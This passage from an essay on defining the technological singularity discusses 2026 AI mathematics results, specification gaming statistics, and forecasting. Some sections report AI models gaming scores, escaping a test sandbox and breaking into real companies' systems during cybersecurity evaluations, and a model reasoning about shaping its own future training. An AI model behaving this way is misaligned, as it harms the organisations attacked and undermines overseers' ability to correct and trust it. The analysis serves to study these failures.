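*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes reinforcement learning on long tasks, in which the model works as an agent and takes many actions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company used a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces for a later version, GLM-5.3. Engineers build the workspaces and decide how to score the results, but the model learns for itself how to score well.

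Some developers also write down principles for their models, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI does in its model spec. Developers can use such a document in training by having a model compare two answers against a principle and rewarding the one it picks. A constitution is the part of this process most like a program, because it consists of written sentences about how to behave. But a computer does not execute it line by line, as it would the rules in a hand-written junk filter. No line of code stops a trained model from lying, and the principle "be honest" affects the model only as far as training on it has changed the parameters.

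| Stage | What people specify | What they leave to training |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The formula's shape, the text and the measure of error | Which facts, skills and habits the model acquires |
| Sample conversations | Good answers to some questions | How to answer all the others |
| Rewards | Tasks and a way to score them | The method of doing each task |
| Written principles | Aims, in ordinary language | What those aims require in a given case |

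The authorship sense fails for every language model because nobody wrote the rules by which the model chooses its words. People wrote the training text, but someone posting a recipe online was not writing rules for a machine. This sense had already begun to fail with Samuel's program, three years before Ulam put the word "singularity" into print, so a definition based on it would place the start of the singularity before Ulam's use of the term.

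The computer still performs each multiplication as its instructions require. Even the variety in a chatbot's answers comes from an instruction to pick the next token at random according to the calculated probabilities, much like the die throw that Turing imagined.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Lovelace doubted that a machine could originate anything, and she gave mathematical truth as her example. In 2026, language models' work in mathematics put her claim to the test.

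On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a puzzle with many variables, each of which can take one of a fixed number of values. Each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, the puzzle is easy to solve, because one can guess a value for one variable and follow the consequences. But Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that it is NP-hard even to tell a puzzle in which nearly all the constraints can hold from one in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, as a result, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard technique provides is also NP-hard for many other problems.

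Aaronson quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing a value as a long string of bits that can be checked by reading only a few of them. The best-known example, the long code, records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the value. A noise test compares the bit at one position with the bit at a slightly altered position, and in a genuine codeword the two usually agree. Moshkovitz said the new code is neither the long code nor a known alternative called the short code, and described it as "some alien craziness". She still suspected that there might be a proof using a more natural code, which suggests that a human expert would have looked for a different code.

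She wrote these private messages within a day of the release, about a paper she found impossible to read without an AI's help. But few people are better placed to recognise a borrowed construction, and she was plainly not trying to flatter the paper, since she complained that its citations were often irrelevant. The proof's correctness does not depend on her reading, because it comes with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Aaronson reported that people had so far understood hardly any of the new proofs.

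Another of the October results was the opposite of what most specialists expected. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation efficiently if it could consult a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. The new proof shows that it could. Turing's machines surprised him largely because he had calculated in a hurry, whereas specialists had had nineteen years to think about this question.

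On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that certain zeros of what is now called the zeta function all lie on a single line. If they do, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be, in that the number of primes up to x differs from a smooth estimate by little more than the square root of x. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, by the number theorist Rubinstein (2026), describes four machine checks of the proof's roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. All four finished without errors, including one by a checking program that other people had written independently.

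When someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away, he advised against being sure of such things. His post the next day, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), takes its title from a 2021 label that dismissed language models as only stringing words together by their likelihood. He was being sarcastic, and had to add a note to say so. The label is the nearest modern equivalent of Lovelace's remark. It still fairly describes how a model produces its next token, but it is no longer a reason to think that a model can't produce anything new.

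The Riemann proof is the more famous achievement, but it is weaker evidence about what a machine can originate by itself. Alpöge steered the work for weeks. He brought an idea from an easier setting and directed Claude to where it might apply, and Claude supplied steps outside Alpöge's expertise. The argument also derives from one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem. The new code in the Unique Games proof is better evidence, because a specialist looked for earlier work it derived from and found none.

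Khot and Riemann supplied the questions in these two cases, so a defender of Lovelace could argue that machines originate answers but not questions. That may be a real limit in these cases, but working on someone else's question does not mean following their program, just as the rules of chess do not determine a grandmaster's moves.

In both cases, moreover, the machines produced a proof that nobody had written or worked out beforehand, and the people who had asked for it were delighted. An unrequested result can also be welcome. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude, asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis, had failed to settle it but had found a different new result. It offered to write this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. If departing from a program means originating something, the best examples so far are of machines serving their users well.

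### Meeting the letter of a goal and missing its point

Machines most often depart from what people want through *specification gaming*, which *Every Model Cheats* (2026) defines as satisfying the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. For example, a model told to make a program run faster might tamper with the clock that times it. Samuel described the same danger in 1959 in his footnote about counting squares.

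*Every Model Cheats* cites 2025 results from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. Frontier models gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks, but in over 30% of runs on a set of research engineering tasks. The second set lets models see more of how their work will be scored, which probably makes shortcuts easier to find. The rate of cheating therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and no single number describes how often a model cheats.

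METR observed that the models showed awareness that their behaviour was not what users intended. Samuel's program contained nothing that represented his wishes, so it could hardly have disregarded them. A model that can describe what the user wanted, and then does something else, is closer to the popular picture of a machine that stops following its program. But it is still doing what its training reinforced if that training rewarded high scores and had no way to distinguish honest ones from dishonest ones.

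Models also game measures outside programming tasks and after training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests models in eight settings that imitate ordinary use, five of which involve no coding. In one, a customer service model can send customers a link for rating the conversation. The model would be gaming the measure if it sent the link more often to friendly customers, who are likely to give a high rating.

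A machine can also behave well by accident, so an observer who judges by results alone will sometimes wrongly credit it with following its designers' intentions. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes small text-based worlds with two scores, one that the model can observe and a hidden one that measures what the designers care about. Without any training on these worlds, frontier models often did well on the first score and badly on the second. In a world designed to test whether a model will let people interrupt it, models got a high hidden score, but only because they had misunderstood the situation. Further reinforcement learning, tried on smaller models, did not fix the problem, because the models settled on a strategy with a reasonably high reward before they came across the safe one.

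Another problem with defining the singularity as the point where machines stop doing only what people intend is that unintended behaviour can become less common when someone repairs a test, and a turning point in history should not be reversible in that way. *Every Model Cheats* summarises a benchmark of 13 models in which the newest Claude models exploited flaws in none of the tasks, while another model did so in 13.9% of cases. Making the test environment more secure cut the exploits by 87.7%.

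### Models that entered real companies' systems

While OpenAI was testing the capabilities of some of its models in the summer of 2026, they got out of an isolated test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to ABC News, OpenAI said the models had identified Hugging Face as a possible source of material they needed to complete the test. Altman made his remark about the singularity a few days after the disclosure, but he was talking about machines that improve themselves.

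OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A fourth incident emerged in August. All four happened during exercises in which a model has to retrieve a secret text, the "flag", from a target computer in a fictional scenario. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration mistake. None of the instructions specified which systems were part of the exercise.

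Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), concluding that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. The researchers reached this view partly by resampling, in which they restarted a model from some point in the record, with the evidence changed, to see whether it acted differently.

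Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. By contrast, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped once it discovered the mistake. That may have been luck, because it carried on in most of the resampled runs.

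Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Clearer evidence changed what it wrote about possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the same model took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so a configuration mistake cannot explain all of this behaviour.

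These models followed the wording of their orders but went against the purpose. They had been told to find the flag, and their orders did not explicitly exclude the systems they attacked. Anthropic found that they never pursued any goal beyond the task, which they tried to stop in some cases, and that they did not try to hide what they had done. But nobody had told them to attack a real company, and anyone who understood the purpose of the exercise would have known that this was out of bounds. The OpenAI case is a clearer departure from instructions, because those models had to get past a barrier that the testers had put there, whereas the Anthropic models already had an open route to the internet.

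The models mostly kept, if anything, too closely to the instructions they had. None of this resembles the revolt in films, where a machine becomes aware of itself and throws off its instructions. It is closer to the danger that Eden found in serious writing on the singularity.

The incidents also test the combined version of the programming criterion, which requires behaviour that nobody wrote, foresaw, wanted or ordered. The Mythos 5 attack seems to qualify. Anthropic had seen milder forms of this behaviour, but its checks before release gave no warning of anything this serious. Another of the four incidents, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, took place in January 2026, and the company discovered it only in August, while assembling records for METR. Break-ins at real companies are serious and may be a warning of worse, but an event that a system's own makers overlook for seven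 months is hardly a turning point in human history.

### A model that seemed to protect its goals

People don't normally expect a model to have a view on how training should change it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its present actions might become training material and so shape later models. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and found this while reading records of routine tests. For example, the model considered that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely in future, and it took this into account in deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to think about this, and the test scenarios did not mention training.

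As far as the researchers could tell, GLM-5.3 took the goals it was protecting to be the ones its developers wanted. Judged by what its developers intended, the model does rather well, since it seemed to be trying to stay as they would wish. But it was also trying to influence the training that is supposed to shape it. A model with bad goals could reason the same way and behave well during training so that its goals would not be changed.

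The model could also be mistaken about what its developers want. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of a tendency, during reinforcement learning, to reason about what earns reward. OpenAI has described how such reasoning can go wrong in a test where the right response is to refuse a dangerous instruction. A model may correctly work out that it is taking a safety test but wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction to pass. If it protected that conclusion from further training, it would keep following a rule its developers never meant to give it.

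The strength of the finding is uncertain because the behaviour was occasional and the evidence for it is what the model wrote. In its second look at the break-ins, Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. The same caution applies to GLM-5.3, including its apparent good intentions.

### Whether "programmed" should now mean "trained"

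A defender of the programming criterion can reply that, because nobody programs these systems in the old way, "what it was programmed to do" should now mean "what it was trained to do". The singularity would then be the point where machines stop doing only what they were trained to do. This is a sensible change of wording, but whether it helps depends on what counts as something a model was trained to do.

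If this means anything that results from training, no learned model could ever meet the criterion, just as no working computer can stop executing its instructions. Training set the parameters, and these, together with the input and some random draws, determine everything the model produces. The new code in the Unique Games proof, the break-ins and a reply about soup would all count as trained behaviour.

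The defender might instead count as programmed only the behaviour that training rewarded. This can be checked, and Anthropic tried something like this check when it searched its training records for the cause of the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident. It found examples of such reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, so the training tasks did not seem to encourage it directly. The company found no single root cause. On this reading, the break-in may well have been a departure from training. But so was the new code, and so is almost any sensible answer to a question the model has never met. Developers train models so that they will cope with new cases, as Samuel's program did whenever an opponent led it into an unfamiliar position. The defender could insist on behaviour that is *very* unlike anything in training, but would then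 have to say how unlike, and there is no clear technical basis for drawing that line.

Another reading is that a model was trained to do whatever its trainers were aiming at. This is probably what most people have in mind, but it is the sense of intention again, which fails whenever a model games a score. Developers also now write their aims down and expect to revise them. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that OpenAI's model spec is meant to apply only "0-3 months ahead of the present", and that Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways. If these documents define what a model was trained to do, a company could change whether the singularity has happened by editing them.

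A model that further training could no longer change would be an important departure from training. The machines of 2026 do not seem to have reached that point. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. Anthropic is cautious about how far the comparison applies to the real world, but it found that adding training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning. GLM-5.3's reasoning about its own training is a reason to keep watching. But a defender who falls back on this kind of departure has switched from asking whether a machine does what it was trained to do to asking whether people can still correct it, which is the control criterion.

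## Vinge's argument that smarter minds make the future unpredictable

Turing's and Samuel's machines surprised the people who had programmed them, but did no harm by it. The predictability criterion is about a much larger surprise, in which nobody can foresee even the general course of events. The main argument for this criterion comes from Vernor Vinge. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, from January 1983, as his first attempt at the idea in print. That piece contains the black-hole comparison, but he gave the full argument only ten years later, in an essay for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre.

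### The argument in steps

Vinge (1993) did not number his premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. Technology will create minds greater than human minds.
2. Those minds, and no longer humans, will drive events.
3. Humans cannot model a mind greater than their own.
4. Forecasting events requires a model of the minds that drive them.
5. Human forecasts therefore stop where such minds appear.

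He left the fourth step unstated, though the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Vinge was confident that smarter-than-human minds were coming, largely because computer hardware was steadily improving. He said he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but he allowed that they might never arrive. Some participants at a 1992 workshop suspected that single brain cells do far more computing than most people believed. If they were right, the computers of the time might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain, and hardware could stop improving long before it caught up.

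Vinge expected smarter minds to take control of events because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that banned such advances would only ensure that someone else got them first. He also expected these minds to work faster than ours. Animals often solve new problems no faster than natural selection, which works by trial and error in the real world. Humans can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave us as far behind as we have left the other animals.

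Vinge's argument depends mostly on the claim that humans cannot model smarter minds, which he supported only by analogy. He distinguished *weak superhumanity*, a human-like mind running faster, from *strong superhumanity*, a better kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life, and plainly thought it would not.

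This distinction limits the argument, because only strong superhumanity gives us a reason to think that people could not model a superhuman mind at all. A human mind running a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. People would fall behind, but they could follow any single conclusion if they took the time.

Vinge also pointed to science-fiction writers, who had "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations soon ran into the unknowable. Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, a piece on Vinge, reports that many of the genre's top writers were unwilling to speculate more than 20 years ahead. This is weak evidence about forecasting, because a novelist needs characters whom readers can understand. Someone could correctly forecast that superhuman minds will run the economy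 without being able to portray one in a novel.

### What Vinge took as essential

In the 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb them. Later in the essay he described the essence as the "intellectual runaway", in which greater minds create still greater ones. Both descriptions are about minds, and he expected those minds to make the future unpredictable.

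He named the event after this effect, though. In 1995 remarks from *Wired* magazine, which Elon University reproduces, he explained that he called it a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Sleeping sickness is also named after a symptom, but doctors define it by the parasite that causes it. Tiredness can have other causes, and a patient can carry the parasite before the sleepiness begins. If superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, then unpredictability is likewise a symptom, which might have some other cause or might never appear. People who cite Vinge for the predictability criterion are treating this symptom as the definition.

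Vinge also described two kinds of surprise. He thought the singularity's arrival would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved, who would protest that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". He also thought that nobody could know what came next, and the predictability criterion concerns only this second kind of surprise. Either could happen without the other. For example, people might see the event coming for years and still understand nothing afterwards.

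### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 the word "singularity" had so many meanings that it annoyed the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2007) divided the discussion into three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a stronger one, and called Vinge's school "event horizon".

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so it speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
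| Event horizon | Minds that improve on human intelligence will make a future different in kind from the past | Knowing what such a mind would do takes a mind at least as smart, so the future is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | The feedback runs away and rapidly produces superintelligence |

According to Yudkowsky, the core claims support each other, but the strong claims tend to contradict each other. Kurzweil's trend lines, for example, conflict with Vinge's horizon. So does the strong version of the intelligence explosion, because it predicts how fast progress will go beyond that horizon and roughly where it will end.

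The core claim of the event-horizon school is only that the future will be different in kind from the past. Someone could still foresee such a future, so the predictability criterion depends on the school's strong claim, which critics had already attacked nine years earlier.

### The debate of 1998

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Hanson explains that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea properly. So in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open debate followed in September on the email list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Several of the comments were later published in an anthology as *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013). Vinge was used to people doubting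 that machines could ever equal humans, but these commentators more often attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the idea into three claims: that progress becomes almost vertical, that superintelligence appears, and that nobody can predict what follows. He asked what we should say if the first two came true but prediction still worked. We could say that there was no singularity, or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but it is a good test of whether a singularity has to be unpredictable. Suppose machines overtook humans at everything and remade the world within a few months, much as a forecaster had predicted. Hardly anyone would say that the accurate forecast meant no singularity had happened.

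Bostrom also thought that defining the singularity by unpredictability created a mental block. The definition implies that knowledge of the world afterwards is impossible, not just scarce. If that were true, nobody would have reason to try to bring about a good singularity, because nobody could tell what present actions would lead to. Vinge's own essay does not go that far. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and wrote that people are free to choose starting conditions that make the result less hostile to them. He admitted that the right nudge might not be clear, but his advice would make no sense if the world after the singularity were completely unknowable.

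Bostrom did make some predictions. He thought a superintelligence would probably spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, economic reasoning would explain some of their behaviour. His most ambitious suggestion was that, unless its makers made a serious mistake, a superintelligence would keep their values and shape the world to fit them. One could then forecast the distant future from what the makers will value. In 2026, such mistakes seem quite likely. Developers cannot fully explain why Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real organisation, so they are badly placed to forecast the behaviour of a far more capable model from the values they meant to give it.

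Vinge had suggested that superhuman minds would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a goldfish's. Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, so the comparison does not apply to creatures that can think abstractly. He thought that one mind can understand another in general terms if it can think abstractly and knows enough about minds. Humans have language, logic and several sciences of the mind, and groups of people understand things that no single member does. Hanson saw the future as "a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than a wall we cannot see past.

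Hanson's argument is a good answer to the claim that we could never understand smarter minds, but a weaker answer to the claim that we could not predict them. Much of what he described is understanding something after it has been explained. With an AI's help, Dana Moshkovitz could describe the strange new code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture within a day of its release, but she had not foreseen that code in all her years of work on the problem.

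Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, questioned what "unknowable" meant. An event is predictable to some degree if we have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, the evidence strongly favoured Bill Clinton over Bob Dole, though nobody could be certain who would win. Nielsen expected forecasts about a world of superhuman machines to be much less reliable than today's, but still useful, partly because physics rules some things out. Such machines would almost certainly be unable to send signals faster than light, for instance. He admitted that he was less sure about social, political and economic institutions, which are what most people want to know about.

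The programmer Hal Finney took the comparison with animals more literally than Vinge had. Finney argued that because insects have no understanding in our sense, it is fairer to ask whether their simple model of the world works when applied to humans than whether they understand us. He thought it often does work. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people trying to catch them, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived around humans. Finney concluded that we may be like ants to superhuman minds and still predict some of their behaviour, as ants can with humans.

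Insects acquired their habits through natural selection, over many generations in which people behaved in much the same way. Those habits are useless against a new insecticide the first time somebody sprays it. Humans would have no such history with superhuman minds. Unlike ants, they could reason about those minds in advance, but then the case for prediction rests on human reasoning rather than on the success of insects.

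In his replies, Vinge told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" for the strong claim, only an intuition. He defended a milder one instead, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable. He had even come to find it plausible that a superhuman mind might be a lot like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. An enormous amount of work would go on below the surface, but the part that made the decisions might not be much deeper than a human. He also said that if the change came slowly, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be a matter of life and death.

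Hanson was disappointed that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". His complaint is harsh, but it is a roughly accurate description of Vinge's definition. A future that is "less knowable" than before differs from the past only by degree, so a further rule is needed to determine where the turning point lies.

### Predicting moves and predicting results

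Yudkowsky illustrated the strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To predict Deep Blue's moves, you would have to play at its level. This is roughly true, but a weak player who cannot predict a single move can still be almost certain who will win.

Chess ratings make this exact. In the Elo system, which many chess organisations use, a player's expected score depends on the difference between the two ratings:

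E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a gap of 700 rating points, 10^(−700/400) is about 0.018, so E is 1/1.018, or about 0.98. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 98 out of 100.

Suppose the weaker player can guess the stronger player's next move half the time, which is generous. The chance of guessing all thirty moves in a game of ordinary length is (½)³⁰, or about one in a billion. The weaker player can therefore predict with great confidence who will win, but has almost no chance of predicting the full sequence of moves.

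The result also becomes easier to predict as the rating gap widens. The expected score is 0.50 between equals, and for the stronger player it rises to 0.76 with a gap of 200 points, 0.91 with 400 and 0.98 with 700. The result is hardest to predict between equals, even though they understand each other's play best. This undermines Vinge's unstated assumption that forecasting events requires a model of the minds that drive them. To predict the result, a spectator needs to know only what the stronger player is trying to achieve and that the player is good at achieving it.

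Chess is a favourable case for prediction in other ways, however. The rules define winning, so everyone knows what both players want. The forecast would fail if a strong player secretly wanted to lose. A player's rating also summarises many earlier games, whereas the first mind of its kind would have no such record.

The expected score of 0.98 doesn't help us predict whether White's queen will still be on the board when the game ends, because the stronger player will keep the queen or give it up as the position requires. If superhuman minds pursued aims of their own, humans might be in the queen's position. We could be confident that the minds would succeed and have no idea whether their success would leave room for us. Vinge's argument therefore holds in a narrower form. Superior ability need not prevent us from predicting the outcome a mind is aiming at, but it can prevent us from predicting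 the means and the side effects.

### How recent forecasts of AI turned out

Nobody can yet check forecasts about a world run by superhuman minds. But machines now outperform people at more and more tasks, and if this makes the future harder to predict, there should be some sign of it in recent forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

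| Who made the forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the first rank in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI would manage three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
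| Todd | AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | No large effect on GDP or employment by now | None |

The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that anyone who expected what they promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

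The researchers made the largest error. Their survey, from December 2024, used as its example the Millennium problems, a famous set of unsolved mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the median forecast. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed two months later. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

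Todd made the forecast in August 2025 about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check. He was more optimistic than most. He also expected a score of 97% in 2030, and machines came close to that more than three years early.

These forecasts were badly wrong, but the errors don't look much like what we would expect if nobody could see ahead at all. In that case, knowledge of the subject would not have helped, and the errors would have fallen on both sides. The better-informed groups mostly did better, and nearly everyone erred in the same direction. A forecaster can correct an error that always goes the same way. Todd says he did so by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

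He traced his mistake to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had often placed his forecasts halfway between the new trend and the old one. He had also misread benchmark scores. Progress was following a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who reads the first rise as "two points" will expect a score of 10% to rise to 12%, when the trend leads to 20%.

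Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that many readers would have considered extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts. By Todd's account, events have moved 70–90% as quickly as it described. But it underestimated how much the largest AI company would be earning in September 2026, putting the figure at $38 billion a year when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The forecasts were worst in mathematics, where machines have advanced furthest, and a defender of Vinge could take that as partial support. But the forecasters were wrong about how soon machines would become so good at mathematics. They weren't trying to predict what a superhuman mathematician would do next. Their errors are examples of the surprise Vinge expected when greater minds arrived, and only slight evidence that nobody could predict what would happen afterwards.

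### Who predicts, what they predict, and how far ahead

The main objection to the predictability criterion is that predictability depends on who is making the forecast, what it is about, and how far ahead it looks. Changing any of these changes the date after which prediction supposedly becomes impossible.

The accuracy of forecasts for the FrontierMath benchmark depended heavily on the forecaster. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 and an actual result of 40.7%. Todd, who follows AI closely, expected only 32% a full year later. But the group that came so close on FrontierMath still underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points.

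Chislenko, another of the commentators in 1998, thought that for most people the singularity had already arrived, because they had never understood how their civilisation was changing. He preferred the term "concept horizon", partly because a horizon depends on the observer and keeps moving. Michael Lorrey went further on the email list and argued that nobody would ever reach the singularity, because as people became more capable they would see further and the horizon would retreat.

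Vinge agreed that someone who was becoming superhuman might be right to speak of a horizon. He kept "singularity" because he expected a change as great as the one from chimpanzee to human, and because a horizon implies that the same person is still there to look at it. A child develops from an embryo, but it would be odd to call the child an embryo that has seen further. This is a fair defence of the word, but it rests on how much minds would change rather than on anyone's failure to predict.

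The accuracy of a forecast depends as much on its subject as on the forecaster. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists forecast 32 milestones, and judged that overall they had got the pace of progress "just right". Yet Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, found that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Both findings can be correct, because a forecast can be about right for AI as a whole and badly wrong for the part that changed most. Similarly, many people who underestimated AI's scores in 2026 were right that the economy would not change much by now.

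Every forecast also fails if it looks far enough ahead. Nobody in 1900 could have described the year 2000 in useful detail. SF Encyclopedia notes that, according to some writers, earlier versions of our culture could not have predicted life with the internet and mobile phones. If such unpredictability is enough for a singularity, there have been many, and the criterion fails the test of excluding trivial cases. For mathematical reasons, even the most intelligent forecaster could not reliably predict the long-range behaviour of some programs, or of chaotic systems such as the weather.

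A future can be hard to predict without anything like a singularity. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, are among the best-known sceptics of the idea that AI will soon overturn everything, but their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) opens with a section headed "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable". A singularity could also be predictable. If a superintelligence published its plans for the next century in plain language and then kept to them, human life might change beyond recognition, yet people would know more about the next hundred years than any generation before them. Vinge could answer that we would not understand the plans in full. But we would understand the parts about how many people would be alive, where they would live and what they would eat.

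### Measuring how far forecasts reach

A defender of the criterion can accept that forecasts differ in their subject and in how far ahead they reach. The defender can still reasonably reply that if the reach of everyone's forecasts fell sharply, on most subjects and at about the same time, that would be a real event that people could measure.

One could do so with tools that forecasters already use. Suppose that a large and varied group answers a fixed list of yes-or-no questions every year, about things such as wars, life expectancy, wages and who governs. They give each answer as a probability, for one, two, five and ten years ahead. When the answers are known, each forecast receives a Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Comparing the average, B, with the average for some simple rule, B₀, gives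 a measure of skill:

skill = 1 − B/B₀

Suppose the forecasters give each of ten events an 80% chance, and eight happen. Their average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so the forecasters' skill is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. If only five of the events happen, the average rises to 0.34 and the skill falls to −0.36, so they would have done better by always answering 50%. The reach of the group's forecasts is the longest interval at which its skill is above zero. If the reach had been about ten years for decades, then fell to six months and stayed there, observers could date the fall to within a year or two and would probably agree about it.

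The measure would need care, because people can be overconfident even about fairly predictable subjects. In Carlini's *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, people gave ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to various questions about AI. Their ranges for how well AI would do in a programming contest were so narrow that at most half could turn out to be right. Low skill might therefore reflect overconfidence rather than an unpredictable future. Adjusting each group's probabilities for its past errors, as Todd did with his own, could partly correct for this.

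It would also matter whether the group included machines. If AI systems could forecast well and people could read their forecasts, the reach of human knowledge might grow just when Vinge expected it to collapse. The fall would also have to last, unlike the one in 2020, when most forecasts about travel and office work failed because of the pandemic but recovered within a few years.

No such general fall is visible so far. In Todd's comparison, forecasts reach only a short way ahead in mathematics and programming, but an ordinary distance for the economy as a whole. If a general fall came, it would meet the tests of being datable, relevant and possible to agree on better than most definitions of the singularity do. But we could not tell its cause from the fall alone. A nuclear war would shorten everyone's forecasts just as sharply, and Vinge would not have called that the singularity unless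 superhuman minds were involved.

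## What mathematics says about predicting programs

Some writers argue that advanced machines will be unpredictable, or impossible to control, no matter how much forecasting improves. They base this on computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer can answer at all. If they are right, the predictability criterion has a firmer basis than Vinge's intuition about greater minds.

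### The halting problem

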